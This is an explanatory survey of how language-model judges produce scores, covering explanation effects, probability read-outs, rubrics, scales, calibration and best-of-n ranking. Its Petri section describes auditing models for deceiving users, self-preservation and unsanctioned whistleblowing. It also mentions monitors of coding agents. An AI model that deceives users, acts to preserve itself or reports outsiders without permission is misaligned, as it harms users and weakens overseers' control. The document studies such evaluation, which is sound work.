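In the pointwise tests on RewardBench, removing the judge's explanation before the score raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points when the score was the expected value and 1.4 points when it was the written digit.

Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to sharpening, meaning that the explanation concentrates the probability on fewer scores. With an explanation, the average standard deviation of scores on RewardBench, on the 1–9 scale, fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 for GPT-4o and from about 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama.

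An idealised example shows how this loses information. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of writing a favourable explanation of a response and then giving it an 8, and a 40% chance of writing a critical one and giving it a 6. If it scores the response immediately and its probabilities reflect the same odds, the expected score is 7.2. If it explains first and always writes the most likely text, it produces the favourable explanation, after which nearly all the probability is on 8. A better response with a 90% chance of a favourable explanation would get 7.8 without reasoning. With reasoning, both responses get about 8, so the scores no longer show which is better.

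The small models account for nearly all of the 6.5-point average gain from skipping the explanation. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points without the explanation when its score was read as the expected value, and it lost 1.1 when the score was read from the digit. On MT-Bench, it did slightly worse without the explanation under both read-outs.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested only one short-explanation prompt per format, with one explanation per response. Averaging scores over several sampled explanations should restore some of the lost spread, but they didn't try this. None of their judges was a model trained to reason at length. Jayarao and colleagues tested such a model on pairs and found that reasoning made its verdicts more stable. Wang, Zhang and Choi's result is therefore a good reason to try small judges without an explanation, but a weak reason to turn off reasoning in a recent large model.

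### Reading the judge's internal signals

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how unstable written scores are. Twelve judges each scored responses to 5,000 prompts ten times, with random sampling. The most consistent judges gave a response its most frequent score in only 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent did so in 40–50%. The scores also clustered near the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5 70B gave an average score between 7 and 8 to the responses that the dataset marks as the worse of each pair.

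Girrbach and colleagues compared the written score with three alternatives, which they call Latent Judges: the expected value, the probability of "yes", and a probe. The probe is a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations at the position where the score would appear. A linear probe closely resembles a reward model's scalar head, but training the probe doesn't change the language model, and the probe uses activations from a model that has already processed grading instructions.

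All three methods always give the same input the same score. The table shows how often each method ranked the preferred response first, averaged over ten benchmarks. Ties between written scores were broken at random. The probes were trained on an existing preference dataset.

| Judge | Written score, 1–10 (%) | Expected value (%) | Probability of "yes" (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | not tested |
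| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

For the first three judges, the expected value did four to six points better than the written score, much as in Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests. Using the expected value barely changed the correlation with people's and GPT-4's ratings of single responses. For Llama, the correlation was 0.60 with the expected value and 0.61 with the written score. This is probably because the correlation depends mostly on telling good responses from bad ones, and whole-number scores are precise enough for that.

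The probability of "yes" is less reliable than Girrbach and colleagues suggest. On pairs, it did worse than the written score for both 70-billion-parameter judges, although Girrbach and colleagues write that it consistently matches or exceeds that score. Its values cluster near 0 and 1, and its correlation with ratings was only 0.52 or 0.53 for the three judges that did best with the expected value.

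The failures in the last two rows show a risk of reading probabilities directly. Girrbach and colleagues explain that Prometheus doesn't follow prompts that ask for a bare number or a bare "yes" or "no", because it learned a different format in training. A model that is likely to start with a sentence puts little probability on any digit. Their formula doesn't rescale the digit probabilities to add up to one, so if 40% of the probability in the example above went to ordinary words, response A's score would fall from 7.9 to 4.7 even though its quality hadn't changed. Rescaling would fix that example, but it wouldn't help if the small probabilities left on the digits were mostly noise.

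Qwen3 14B wrote sensible scores, but its expected values were poor. The contrast was even greater when the judges ranked the responses of 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts. Using the expected value instead of the written score raised Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5 Mini's ordering from 0.30 to 0.45 but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 0.40 to −0.15. With the probe, Qwen's correlation was 0.46, which suggests that its activations held information about quality that its digit probabilities did not. Anyone using expected values should therefore test them on the particular judge and prompt first.

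### One rubric or many pieces

The studies so far mostly asked for an overall impression of quality. When experts have written down what a good answer contains, the judge can apply their rubric in one go or take it item by item. RAND, an American research organisation, compared five such methods in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026):

- Single rubric puts the task, the rubric and the scale in one prompt and asks for one score.
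- Metaprompting first has a language model rewrite the rubric, with more detailed rules, examples and a role for the judge to play.
- List-of-items makes a separate call for each item, gets a 0 or a 1, and adds them up.
- Criteria decomposition has a language model break the rubric into criteria and subcriteria. An optimiser then sets their weights using 85 synthetic graded responses.
- DSPy, a software framework, searches for prompt wording that reduces the error on synthetic graded responses.

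The researchers tested the methods on four sets of responses graded by experts. PERSUADE contributed 235 school essays, graded from 1 to 6. HarmBench contributed 596 responses to harmful requests, graded from 0 to 3 for how far the model complied. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialised biology questions, with up to 22 rubric items each. TwistDNA contains logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, which biologists graded from 0 to 6. Five models served as judges, all at temperature 0, which makes a model write its most probable text.

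The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert grade after adjusting for the length of the scale, so lower is better. Dashes mark combinations that the researchers didn't report.

| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List-of-items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
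| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| DSPy | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, and tied for the lowest in one more. Its lead on the essays and the biology questions was often within the margin of error. It did much better by comparison on the other two datasets, mainly because some of the elaborate methods failed badly there.

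Dev and colleagues highlight a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points. They got this figure by comparing the single rubric on newer models with the same rubric on weaker baseline judges, an early Prometheus on HarmBench and GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA. The reduction therefore came from using a better model, not a different method.

They suggest that rewriting the rubric adds noise, and that DSPy and the weight optimiser were fitted to synthetic responses that didn't resemble the real ones. On TwistDNA, four of the five judges had the same error with DSPy, 0.188. That would happen if the optimised prompt led each of them to give every log the same score.

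The single-rubric prompts probably also had an advantage because they took their wording from the original rubrics, which the experts had used to produce the grades. Rewriting or reweighting a rubric can move the judge towards a different standard from the experts'. The advantage may be smaller where the available rubric is vague, or where nobody has written one.

Splitting the rubric helped some weaker models. On the biology questions, scoring each item separately cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155, and GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini improved slightly. Dev and colleagues think small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. Splitting requires one model call per item, up to 22 for a single answer.

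The researchers also ran a small pilot with non-experts, three for the essays and three for the biology questions. The non-experts' errors were 0.159 on the essays and 0.187 on the biology questions. Both were higher than GPT-4.1's with the single rubric, but only the difference on the essays was statistically significant.

### Choosing the scale

Developers choose between 5-, 10- and 100-point scales more or less by habit. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one group consistently gives higher scores than the other.

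Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement on four of the six benchmarks that supplied the items. On MT-Bench, the benchmark most like ordinary chatbot evaluation, agreement was highest on 0–10, at 0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100.

These differences are far smaller than those between judges in the same study. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with people was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement on the 0–100 scale also rose from 0.704 to 0.784 when the researchers changed the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1, a bigger change than the overall gap between the best and worst scales. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items. People also used each scale, so the results partly reflect how the scale affected them.

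Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a judge could give 3.7 out of 5. Their study therefore shows the effect of a scale's numerical range but gives little evidence on how many distinct scores a judge should be able to choose from.

Converting a judge's scores from one scale to another is risky. If a judge applied the same opinion on every scale, its scores would match after rescaling. In one comparison of six judges on three scales, the average agreement between a judge's own scores was above 0.94 for rating how similar two sentences are, but only 0.74 on MT-Bench, which uses open-ended responses. For such responses, an 8 out of 10 may not correspond to a 4 out of 5 from the same judge.

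Girrbach and colleagues varied the number of points, asking for whole numbers from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. They report agreement with GPT-4's preferences both with and without counting ties as correct, and the difference between the two is the tie rate. For Llama 3 70B, the longer scale cut ties from 42.5% to 27.1% of pairs. Correct orderings rose by 11.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 4.3, so the extra points added information about which response was better. For InternLM2.5 20B, ties fell from 69.0% to 33.8%, but correct orderings rose by 17.4 points and wrong ones by 17.8, about what breaking those ties at random would have produced.

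A much longer scale doesn't necessarily reduce ties either. When Wang, Zhang and Choi extended the scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied in 20% of pairs instead of 17%, perhaps because the model tends to output round numbers. Its accuracy using the most probable score fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. When they rounded the expected value to the nearest whole number, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5%, since rounding discards less on a longer scale. With the unrounded expected value, accuracy stayed at 79.3% for Llama and fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o.

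## What a single score can say about absolute quality

A comparison shows which of two responses is better, but not whether either is good. Suppose two answers to a question about a drug overdose both advise waiting until morning, and one is clearer. A judge that compares them will rightly pick the clearer answer, even though someone who follows it could die.

Comparisons can provide some of this information, but only if they include an absolute judgment. Some interfaces have a "both are bad" button. A developer can also compare each response with an answer that barely meets the required standard, so that a win means the response is good enough, but someone first has to decide which answer barely meets it.

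Exam marking is the most familiar case where the absolute level of quality matters. A student who sets up a problem correctly and then slips in the algebra might earn 9 points out of 14, and that mark shouldn't depend on how the next student did. Similarly, a company may let a support chatbot send a reply only if a judge gives it at least 7 out of 10. Often there is only one draft, and the choice is between sending it and passing the customer to a person. Safety reviewers usually want to know whether a model deceived the user in a particular conversation. Ranking that conversation as more deceptive than another wouldn't help much, since the model may have been honest in both.

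### Scoring transcripts in an alignment audit

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for this last kind of review. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, such as a wealth-management firm that plans to push its clients into risky investments to raise its own fees. An "auditor" model then plays the user, invents any files and tools the scenario needs, and talks to the model under test over many turns. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deceiving the user or trying to preserve itself. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has 38 dimensions and more than 170 scenarios, and the judge cites specific messages to support its scores.

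Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools.

The judge scores each transcript separately, so the method is pointwise, but Anthropic warns that a model's overall scores are "rarely useful in absolute terms". Its first published run tested 14 models on 111 scenarios, with five models taking turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. Anthropic explains that many of the scenarios weren't meant to bring out the particular behaviour being scored. A low average for self-preservation may therefore mean only that few scenarios gave the model a reason to preserve itself, even if every individual score were perfect.

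Individual scores are also imperfect. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the correlation between the two scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. One judge, o4-mini, tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and underrated worrying transcripts compared with the other judges. Judges also sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned for something the rubric explicitly excluded. Anthropic reports anecdotally that this happened less when the form included extra dimensions, such as "disappointing behavior", where the judge could record the problem instead. If so, a score on one dimension depends partly on which other dimensions are on the form.

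Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, part of the tool's documentation, advises users to look at differences between runs instead of absolute scores. It tells them to keep the rubric fixed and to rerun every side of a comparison if they change it. Before reading any other score, they should check that the auditor set up a coherent scenario and that the model under test didn't realise it was in a test.

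Comparing two models' scores removes any error the judge makes equally on both, but not an error that depends on which model it is scoring. As a judge, GPT-5 gave lower misalignment scores to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini than other judges did, while agreeing with them more closely on other developers' models. Part of any gap in its scores between a Claude model and an OpenAI model would therefore come from the judge.

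For some purposes, Anthropic relies on the absolute value of a single score. To measure how often models report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, it counted only the transcripts that scored 9 or 10 for that behaviour. Using a threshold like this requires something different from the scale than taking an average does.

### Ordinal and interval scores

On an ordinal reading, a higher score means only that the response is better, so the difference in quality between a 2 and a 5 may be larger or smaller than the difference between a 5 and an 8. On an interval reading, equal differences in score mean equal differences in quality.

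Which model has the higher average can depend on the spacing of the scale, and an ordinal scale has no fixed spacing. Suppose model A's two responses both score 5, while model B's score 2 and 9. B has the higher average, at 5.5. If the scores are only ordinal, we can relabel the 5s as 7s without losing any information, since they still fall between 2 and 9. But A now averages 7 while B still averages 5.5, so A comes out ahead.

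| Use | What the scores need |
|---|---|
| Picking the best response to one prompt | the right order within that prompt |
| Finding the 50 worst transcripts | the right order across all transcripts |
| Accepting everything above a cut-off | the right order across prompts, and a known quality level at the cut-off |
| Comparing average scores | equal steps in quality, and the same scale for every prompt |
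| Comparing the sizes of two improvements | equal steps in quality |

Unlike an average, a threshold doesn't need equal steps between scores. A developer could have people label a few hundred responses as acceptable or not, find that 80% of those scoring 7 and 95% of those scoring 8 are acceptable, and set the cut-off at 8. But a judge that scores every response two points too high makes that cut-off too lenient, while the difference between two averages stays the same. Raw Bradley-Terry rewards lack the fixed level that a common cut-off needs.

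Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) uses rank correlation to assess judges for tasks like finding the worst 50 cases, and average distance from a reference score for tasks where every score above 8 triggers a review. The judges that did best on one measure weren't always best on the other. Some were consistently harsh and others lenient, so the same cut-off would send a person many cases with one judge and few with another. For most judges, scoring each case several times and averaging barely reduced this bias, because averaging removes random variation but not consistent harshness or leniency. Averaging different judges worked better because their biases partly cancelled. The reference scores came from a more elaborate pipeline of language models, so the distances measure disagreement with that pipeline and not necessarily with people.

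### How closely judges' scores match people's

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges directly with people on a web search task. Four small open models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, rated how relevant passages were to search queries. Human assessors had already labelled the same passages, from two public test collections, on a scale from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The models rated each passage separately, once on that four-point scale and once as relevant or not.

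On the four-point scale, the judges gave a higher label than the assessor in 45% to 67% of cases, depending on the model and the collection, and a lower one in 5% to 12%. On average, their labels were 0.46 to 0.90 points higher than the assessor's, on a scale whose ends are three points apart. They rarely gave the top label to passages that people called irrelevant, but they often gave them one of the middle labels.

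When asked only whether a passage was relevant or not, the judges overrated 19% to 45% of passages. Some of this may come from where they drew the line between the two. The human scale calls a label of 1 "related", but the official rules count it as not relevant, and a judge could reasonably call a related passage relevant. Yu and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, because overrating was less common when they applied the official cut-off to the four-point labels. Defining the levels in words and applying the threshold afterwards seems safer than asking the judge for a yes or no.

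The judges' confidence did not help find the errors. On one collection, Gemma's average probability for its chosen label was 0.987 when it correctly labeled a passage relevant and 0.989 when it did so wrongly. Yu and colleagues conclude that overrating is a systematic bias rather than random variation. They suspect that the judges rely partly on surface features, because shortening a passage without changing its meaning tended to lower its label.

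If the excess is systematic, a developer can estimate it from human labels and subtract it, but the subtraction wouldn't correct the order of the passages. The size of the excess is probably different for the much larger models that developers now use as judges.

Yu and colleagues also look for overrating in pairwise comparisons, which is harder to justify. They showed the judges two passages in both orders and counted a tie when the choice changed with the order. Nearly a third of the pairs that matched a top-rated passage with an unacceptable one ended in a tie, which they interpret as overrating the unacceptable passage. But the same tie would occur if the judge underrated the top-rated one. When a judge fails to tell two passages apart, a comparison can't show whether it rates both high or both low.

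*RealMath-Eval* used stronger judges on a task with partial credit. It took 16 students' solutions to each of 14 high-school exam problems, 224 in all. The judge received the problem, a reference solution with points for each step, and one student's solution. It went through the steps and then gave a total score. To see whether judges do better on text written by models, the researchers also had language models write 224 solutions in the style of students. Human experts marked both sets in the same way.

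| Judge | Students: exact mark (%) | Students: off by 2 or more (%) | Models: exact mark (%) | Models: off by 2 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9 | 26.3 | 57.8 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7 | 28.7 | 67.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 41.1 | 51.6 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9 | 48.7 | 37.4 | 43.4 |

A second human marker, who marked 50 of the students' solutions without seeing the first marks, gave the same mark to 82% of them and never differed by 2 or more points. The rubric was therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently. The mean squared error on students' solutions was 0.18 for the second marker and between 2.67 and 7.57 for the judges. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of about 0.4 points for the second marker and 1.6 to 2.8 for the judges.

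Newer models may well do better than these four. In most training and evaluation, judges score language models' responses, so the columns for model-written solutions are more relevant. Even in those columns, the best judge was off by 2 or more points about one time in eight.

To find out why the judges went wrong, the researchers examined the 64 student solutions on which Gemini was off by 2 or more. The disagreement was over how heavily to penalise a mistake in 41% of these cases, gaps in the logic in 31%, and skipped steps or unusual presentation in 28%. In one case, a student simplified a trigonometric expression incorrectly in the second line and used the wrong function from then on. Gemini flagged the error as major but gave credit for the later steps because they followed from it. It gave the solution 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. **A judge can interpret a response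 correctly and still give it the wrong score**, because it lacks information on how much the people who set the scale would deduct.

Gemini marked too generously in all four cases that the study presents in detail. But the researchers chose these cases as examples, and squared errors don't show whether a mark was too high or too low, so it isn't clear how much of the overall error comes from leniency.

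*RealMath-Eval* also suggests that the gap between the two sets of solutions arises because students' mistakes are more varied and less predictable than models'. When a small language model read each faulty passage step by step, its probability for the most expected part of the next step averaged 0.33 for model-written mistakes and 0.11 for students'. Simpler explanations found little support. Telling Gemini to verify the solution before marking it raised the share of marks that were off by 2 or more from 28.7% to 34.8%. Qwen and Gemini still gave the exact mark less than 40% of the time when shown two marked solutions to the same problem. When the researchers rewrote 72 badly marked solutions in a standard format, the marks for 89% of them were still off by 2 or more.

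These tests make it unlikely that handwriting conventions or vague instructions are the cause, but they don't establish that unpredictability is, because the two sets of solutions could differ in other ways. For example, if students skip more steps than models do, a judge that doesn't penalize skipped steps will make more errors on students' work, and rewriting the format without adding the missing steps wouldn't help. DeepSeek was also nearly as inaccurate on model-written solutions (a mean squared error of 7.12, against 7.57 on students' solutions), so most of its error must have some other cause.

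### Scores from reviewers with unknown scales

A more radical objection is that a score means nothing until we know how the person who gave it uses the scale. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote an earlier paper's claim that a raw 7 out of 10 "in the absence of any other information is potentially useless". People who accept this often keep only the ranking implied by each reviewer's scores. Wang and Shah prove that the scores contain more information than the rankings, even if reviewers use their scales in the most misleading way possible.

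Their simplest setting has two items, say two papers submitted to a conference, with true values x₁ and x₂. A coin toss decides which of two reviewers reads which paper. Reviewer 1 turns a true value x into the score f₁(x), and reviewer 2 turns it into f₂(x). Nobody else knows these functions. The only restriction is that a better paper always gets a higher score from the same reviewer. Since each reviewer has scored only one paper, there are no rankings to use, and someone who ignores the numbers can only guess which paper is better.

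Picking the paper with the higher score can be no better than guessing. Suppose the true values lie between 0 and 1, reviewer 1 reports them honestly, and reviewer 2 adds 1 to everything. Reviewer 2's paper then always gets the higher score, but it is the better paper only half the time.

No other fixed rule is guaranteed to beat guessing either. Any rule other than "pick the higher score" must pick the lower one in at least one case, for example when reviewer 1 gives the first paper 0.8 and reviewer 2 gives the second 0.5. Suppose both reviewers would give the first paper 0.8 and the second 0.5, and the first is better. The rule is then wrong whenever the coin toss assigns the first paper to reviewer 1 and the second to reviewer 2. That happens half the time, so the rule can't be right more than half the time.

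Wang and Shah's solution is to pick the higher score with a probability that depends on the gap d between the scores:

P(pick the higher score) = (1 + w(d)) / 2

Here w can be any function that starts at 0 or above, always rises with d and stays below 1, such as w(d) = d/(1 + d). With scores of 0.8 and 0.5, the gap is 0.3, w is 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.23, and the rule picks the higher score with a probability of about 0.62. A larger gap brings this probability closer to 1.

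To see why this always beats guessing, suppose that paper 1 is better and look at its lead over paper 2 under each assignment:

- Reviewer 1 has paper 1: the lead is f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂).
- Reviewer 2 has paper 1: the lead is f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₂).

Adding the two leads gives [f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂)] + [f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂)]. Both brackets are positive because each reviewer would score the better paper higher. The sum is therefore positive, so if one assignment puts the worse paper ahead, the other must put the better paper ahead by a wider margin, and the rule gives more weight to wider margins.

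Suppose the true values are 0.8 and 0.5. If the reviewer who adds 1 scores the worse paper, the better paper trails by 0.7, with 0.8 against 1.5. If that reviewer scores the better paper, it leads by 1.3, with 1.8 against 0.5. The rule picks the better paper with probability 0.29 in the first case and 0.78 in the second, which average 0.54.

That is a small improvement, and the randomised rule loses accuracy when both reviewers are honest. On these two papers, it would then be right only 62% of the time, while picking the higher score would always be right. In a simulation with true values drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when both reviewers were honest, and about 9% fewer when one of them added 1. Picking the higher score would have made no errors with honest reviewers and as many as guessing when one added 1.

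Collecting more scores doesn't remove the difficulty. If each paper has many reviewers but no reviewer sees both papers, comparing the average or median scores can still do no better than guessing, for instance because one reviewer's bias outweighs all the others. Pairing up the scores, applying the randomised rule to each pair and taking a majority vote does beat guessing. Wang and Shah also quote John Langford, a programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who tried to correct for reviewers' biases by normalising their scores and found that this generally did harm.

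The theorem counters the claim that only rankings matter, but it doesn't make a single 7 out of 10 meaningful. The rule needs a second score for comparison, and it estimates only which item is better. If a reviewer's scoring function could be any function that rises with quality, a 7 could stand for any level of quality. Interpreting the 7 requires knowledge about the function, which can come from a rubric, from scored examples, or from checking the reviewer's past scores against known cases.

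The ordering problem disappears when one judge scores both items. Both scores then come from a single function f, so the better item always scores higher, assuming no random variation. Pointwise scoring with a fixed judge is meant to work this way, with no need to randomise. But a language model counts as one judge only if it applies the same f to everything. If it is more lenient on some prompts, or on responses from its own model family, its scores behave like those of two different reviewers. The coin toss doesn't help in that case, and the randomised rule's guarantee no longer holds, because the leniency depends on the item.

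### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Even a consistent judge may give too little weight to a quality that it can't easily assess without a comparison. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) demonstrated this in people. In one experiment, participants imagined that they were music students shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Participants who saw only one dictionary were willing to pay an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. Those who saw both would pay $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

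Hsee's explanation is that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little effect on what they would pay. Everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. When people see the two dictionaries together, they learn that one has twice as many entries, and the number of entries then outweighs the cover.

Model responses have qualities of both kinds. A judge can spot a spelling mistake in a single response, but will find it harder to tell whether a list of five possible causes for a symptom is thorough without knowing that another response found twelve. If language-model judges resemble Hsee's participants, they will give the tidy, incomplete answer a higher score when they see each response separately, but prefer the thorough one when they compare the two.

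They may not, because a language model has read a great deal of medical text and may know how long such a list should be. A proper test would have the same judge score pairs of responses both separately and together. In each pair, one response would be better on a quality that is easy to judge alone, and the other on a quality that is hard to judge alone. Yu and colleagues used the same judges in both formats, but they chose their pairs by relevance label, not to set two qualities against each other, so their results don't settle the question. In *SCAN*, a judge became more accurate when it had criteria drawn from several models' answers to the same prompt. This fits Hsee's explanation, but the judge may have improved simply because its instructions were more detailed.

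Hsee's account suggests putting the missing reference point in the rubric, which keeps the scoring pointwise. An instruction to reward thoroughness leaves the judge to guess what counts as thorough. If the rubric states that good answers usually cover ten or more causes and weak ones fewer than five, the judge can assess a single list without seeing another.

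## How separate scores rank responses to the same prompt

To choose between two responses to the same prompt, a developer doesn't need to know what a 7 means. Subtracting one score from the other is enough:

D = J(x, y₁) − J(x, y₂)

The response with the higher score ranks higher, and equal scores are a tie. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the size of the difference between the scores also gives the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. With a prompted judge, only the order of the scores has a clear meaning.

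Subtracting one response's score from the other's removes anything the two scores share, such as 10 undeserved points given to every answer about medicine. Errors that affect only one response remain, such as a bonus for a confident tone or random noise in the judgment. Subtraction also can't recover a difference in quality that the scores didn't capture.

### How ties arise

A longer scale allows finer distinctions only if the judge uses the extra scores. For example, a judge may round both an 84 and an 86 to 85. If a judge gives each score from 1 to 10 equally often, two unrelated responses tie 10% of the time. If it gives a 10 to 70% of responses, a 9 to 20% and an 8 to the rest, they tie 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. That is more often than on a three-point scale with each score used equally, where they would tie 33% of the time.

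Some judge models bunch their scores more than others. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of how to evaluate solutions to research-level mathematics problems, several language models scored solutions from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while the Qwen models' scores clustered near 10. In the tests by Girrbach and colleagues, the twelve judges gave both responses the same score in between 22.9% and 47.7% of pairs, even on a 1–10 scale, although GPT-4 preferred one response in each pair.

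Some ties are correct, because two responses can be equally good. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of how to test automatic measures of translation quality, therefore counts pairs tied only by people separately from pairs tied only by the automatic measure. Only the second group matters here, where people judged one translation better but the measure scored both the same.

### Prompt averages and residuals

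A judge can also use the whole scale and still rank responses badly, if its scores depend more on the prompt than on the response. Suppose a judge and a reference (say, a panel of experts) score two answers to each of two prompts:

| Answer | Judge | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first answer | 90 | 85 |
| Prompt A, second answer | 85 | 90 |
| Prompt B, first answer | 50 | 45 |
| Prompt B, second answer | 45 | 50 |

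The correlation between the two columns is 0.97, yet the judge scores the worse answer higher for both prompts. Its scores correctly reflect that prompt B gets worse answers than prompt A, but that doesn't help in choosing between two answers to B.

To separate the two kinds of agreement, we can split each score into the average for its prompt and a residual:

S(x, i) = μ(x) + ε(x, i)

Here i numbers the responses to prompt x, μ(x) is their average score, and the residual ε(x, i) is how far response i's score is above or below that average. In the table, the judge's average for prompt A is 87.5 and its residuals are +2.5 and −2.5. The reference has the same average, but its residuals are −2.5 and +2.5.

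Best-of-n selection compares responses to one prompt, so μ(x) is the same for all of them. The response with the highest score is always the one with the highest residual. **Only the residuals affect which response wins.**

The overall correlation mixes the two parts. Because the residuals for each prompt average zero, the covariance between judge scores S and reference scores O splits cleanly:

Cov(S, O) = Cov(μ_S, μ_O) + Cov(ε_S, ε_O)

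The first term measures agreement about prompts, and the second measures agreement about responses to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the residuals alone, and it is −1 in the example.

Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem first. *Ties Matter* describes two ways to correlate automatic scores with human ones. One pools all the translations, and the other computes a correlation among the translations of each source sentence and averages the results. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that the correlation dropped for most measures under the second method. BLEU, an old measure based on word overlap with a reference translation, was an exception. The paper suggests the drop occurs because most newer measures are trained to predict the quality of one translation at a time. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*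 (2025) includes an extreme case, a measure deliberately limited to the source text. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can't rank them, but it can still do well on pooled data if some sentences are harder to translate than others.

### A test on 5,000 prompts

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how this affects best-of-n selection. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same system prompt, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and each also had a stored reference label between 0 and 1.

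The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain from selection that the judge captures:

recovery = (average label of the judge's picks − average label of random picks) / (average label of the best responses − average label of random picks)

Recovery is 100% for perfect selection and 0% for random selection. Suppose the four responses to a prompt have labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick has an average label of 0.7425, and the best pick has a label of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same score, its pick is random and recovery averages 0%. If it scores the second response highest, it does worse than random, and recovery on that prompt is −27%.

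| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall correlation with the reference | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs with equal judge scores | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 67.6% |
| Prompts on which the judge picked the best response | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Picking at random would find the best of four responses about 25% of the time. The average label, calculated from other figures in the paper, is about 0.76 for random selection, 0.78 for the judge's selection, and 0.85 for perfect selection.

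The overall correlation of 0.47 comes mostly from agreement about which prompts have higher average scores. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, so differences within prompts contribute √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.06 to the overall correlation, and differences between prompts contribute the other 0.41. If we replaced each score from the judge with the judge's average score for that prompt, the scores could no longer rank responses to the same prompt, but the overall correlation would rise slightly to about 0.48.

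Landesberg works out an ideal case in which quality and scores follow normal distributions and there are no ties. Recovery then equals the within-prompt correlation. With a correlation of 0.27, a response that scores z standard deviations above its prompt's average has an expected quality 0.27z standard deviations above average, so choosing the top-scoring response should gain 27% as much over the average as choosing the best one. Actual recovery was 6 points lower, which Landesberg attributes to ties and other departures from the ideal. Ties may reduce recovery by more than 6 points, because they can also lower the correlation itself.

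### Why there were so many ties

The judge used only about 20 of the scale's 101 values. The paper's own simulation suggests that this wasn't the main reason for the ties, although Landesberg treats it as such. With the judge's underlying accuracy held fixed, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels, 51.1% with 10 and 40.8% with 5, so having only 20 levels lowered recovery by less than 3 percentage points. If a judge used 20 values evenly, unrelated responses would tie 5% of the time. The actual tie rate of 66.5% suggests that the judge gave most responses to a prompt one of a few neighbouring values, or didn't distinguish between them.

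Landesberg also rounded the scores to 20 levels, which changed almost nothing because the scores already took only about 20 values. Recovery stayed at 20.7% on a subset of the prompts. Landesberg took this as a sign that coarseness isn't the full explanation, but the test provides little evidence either way.

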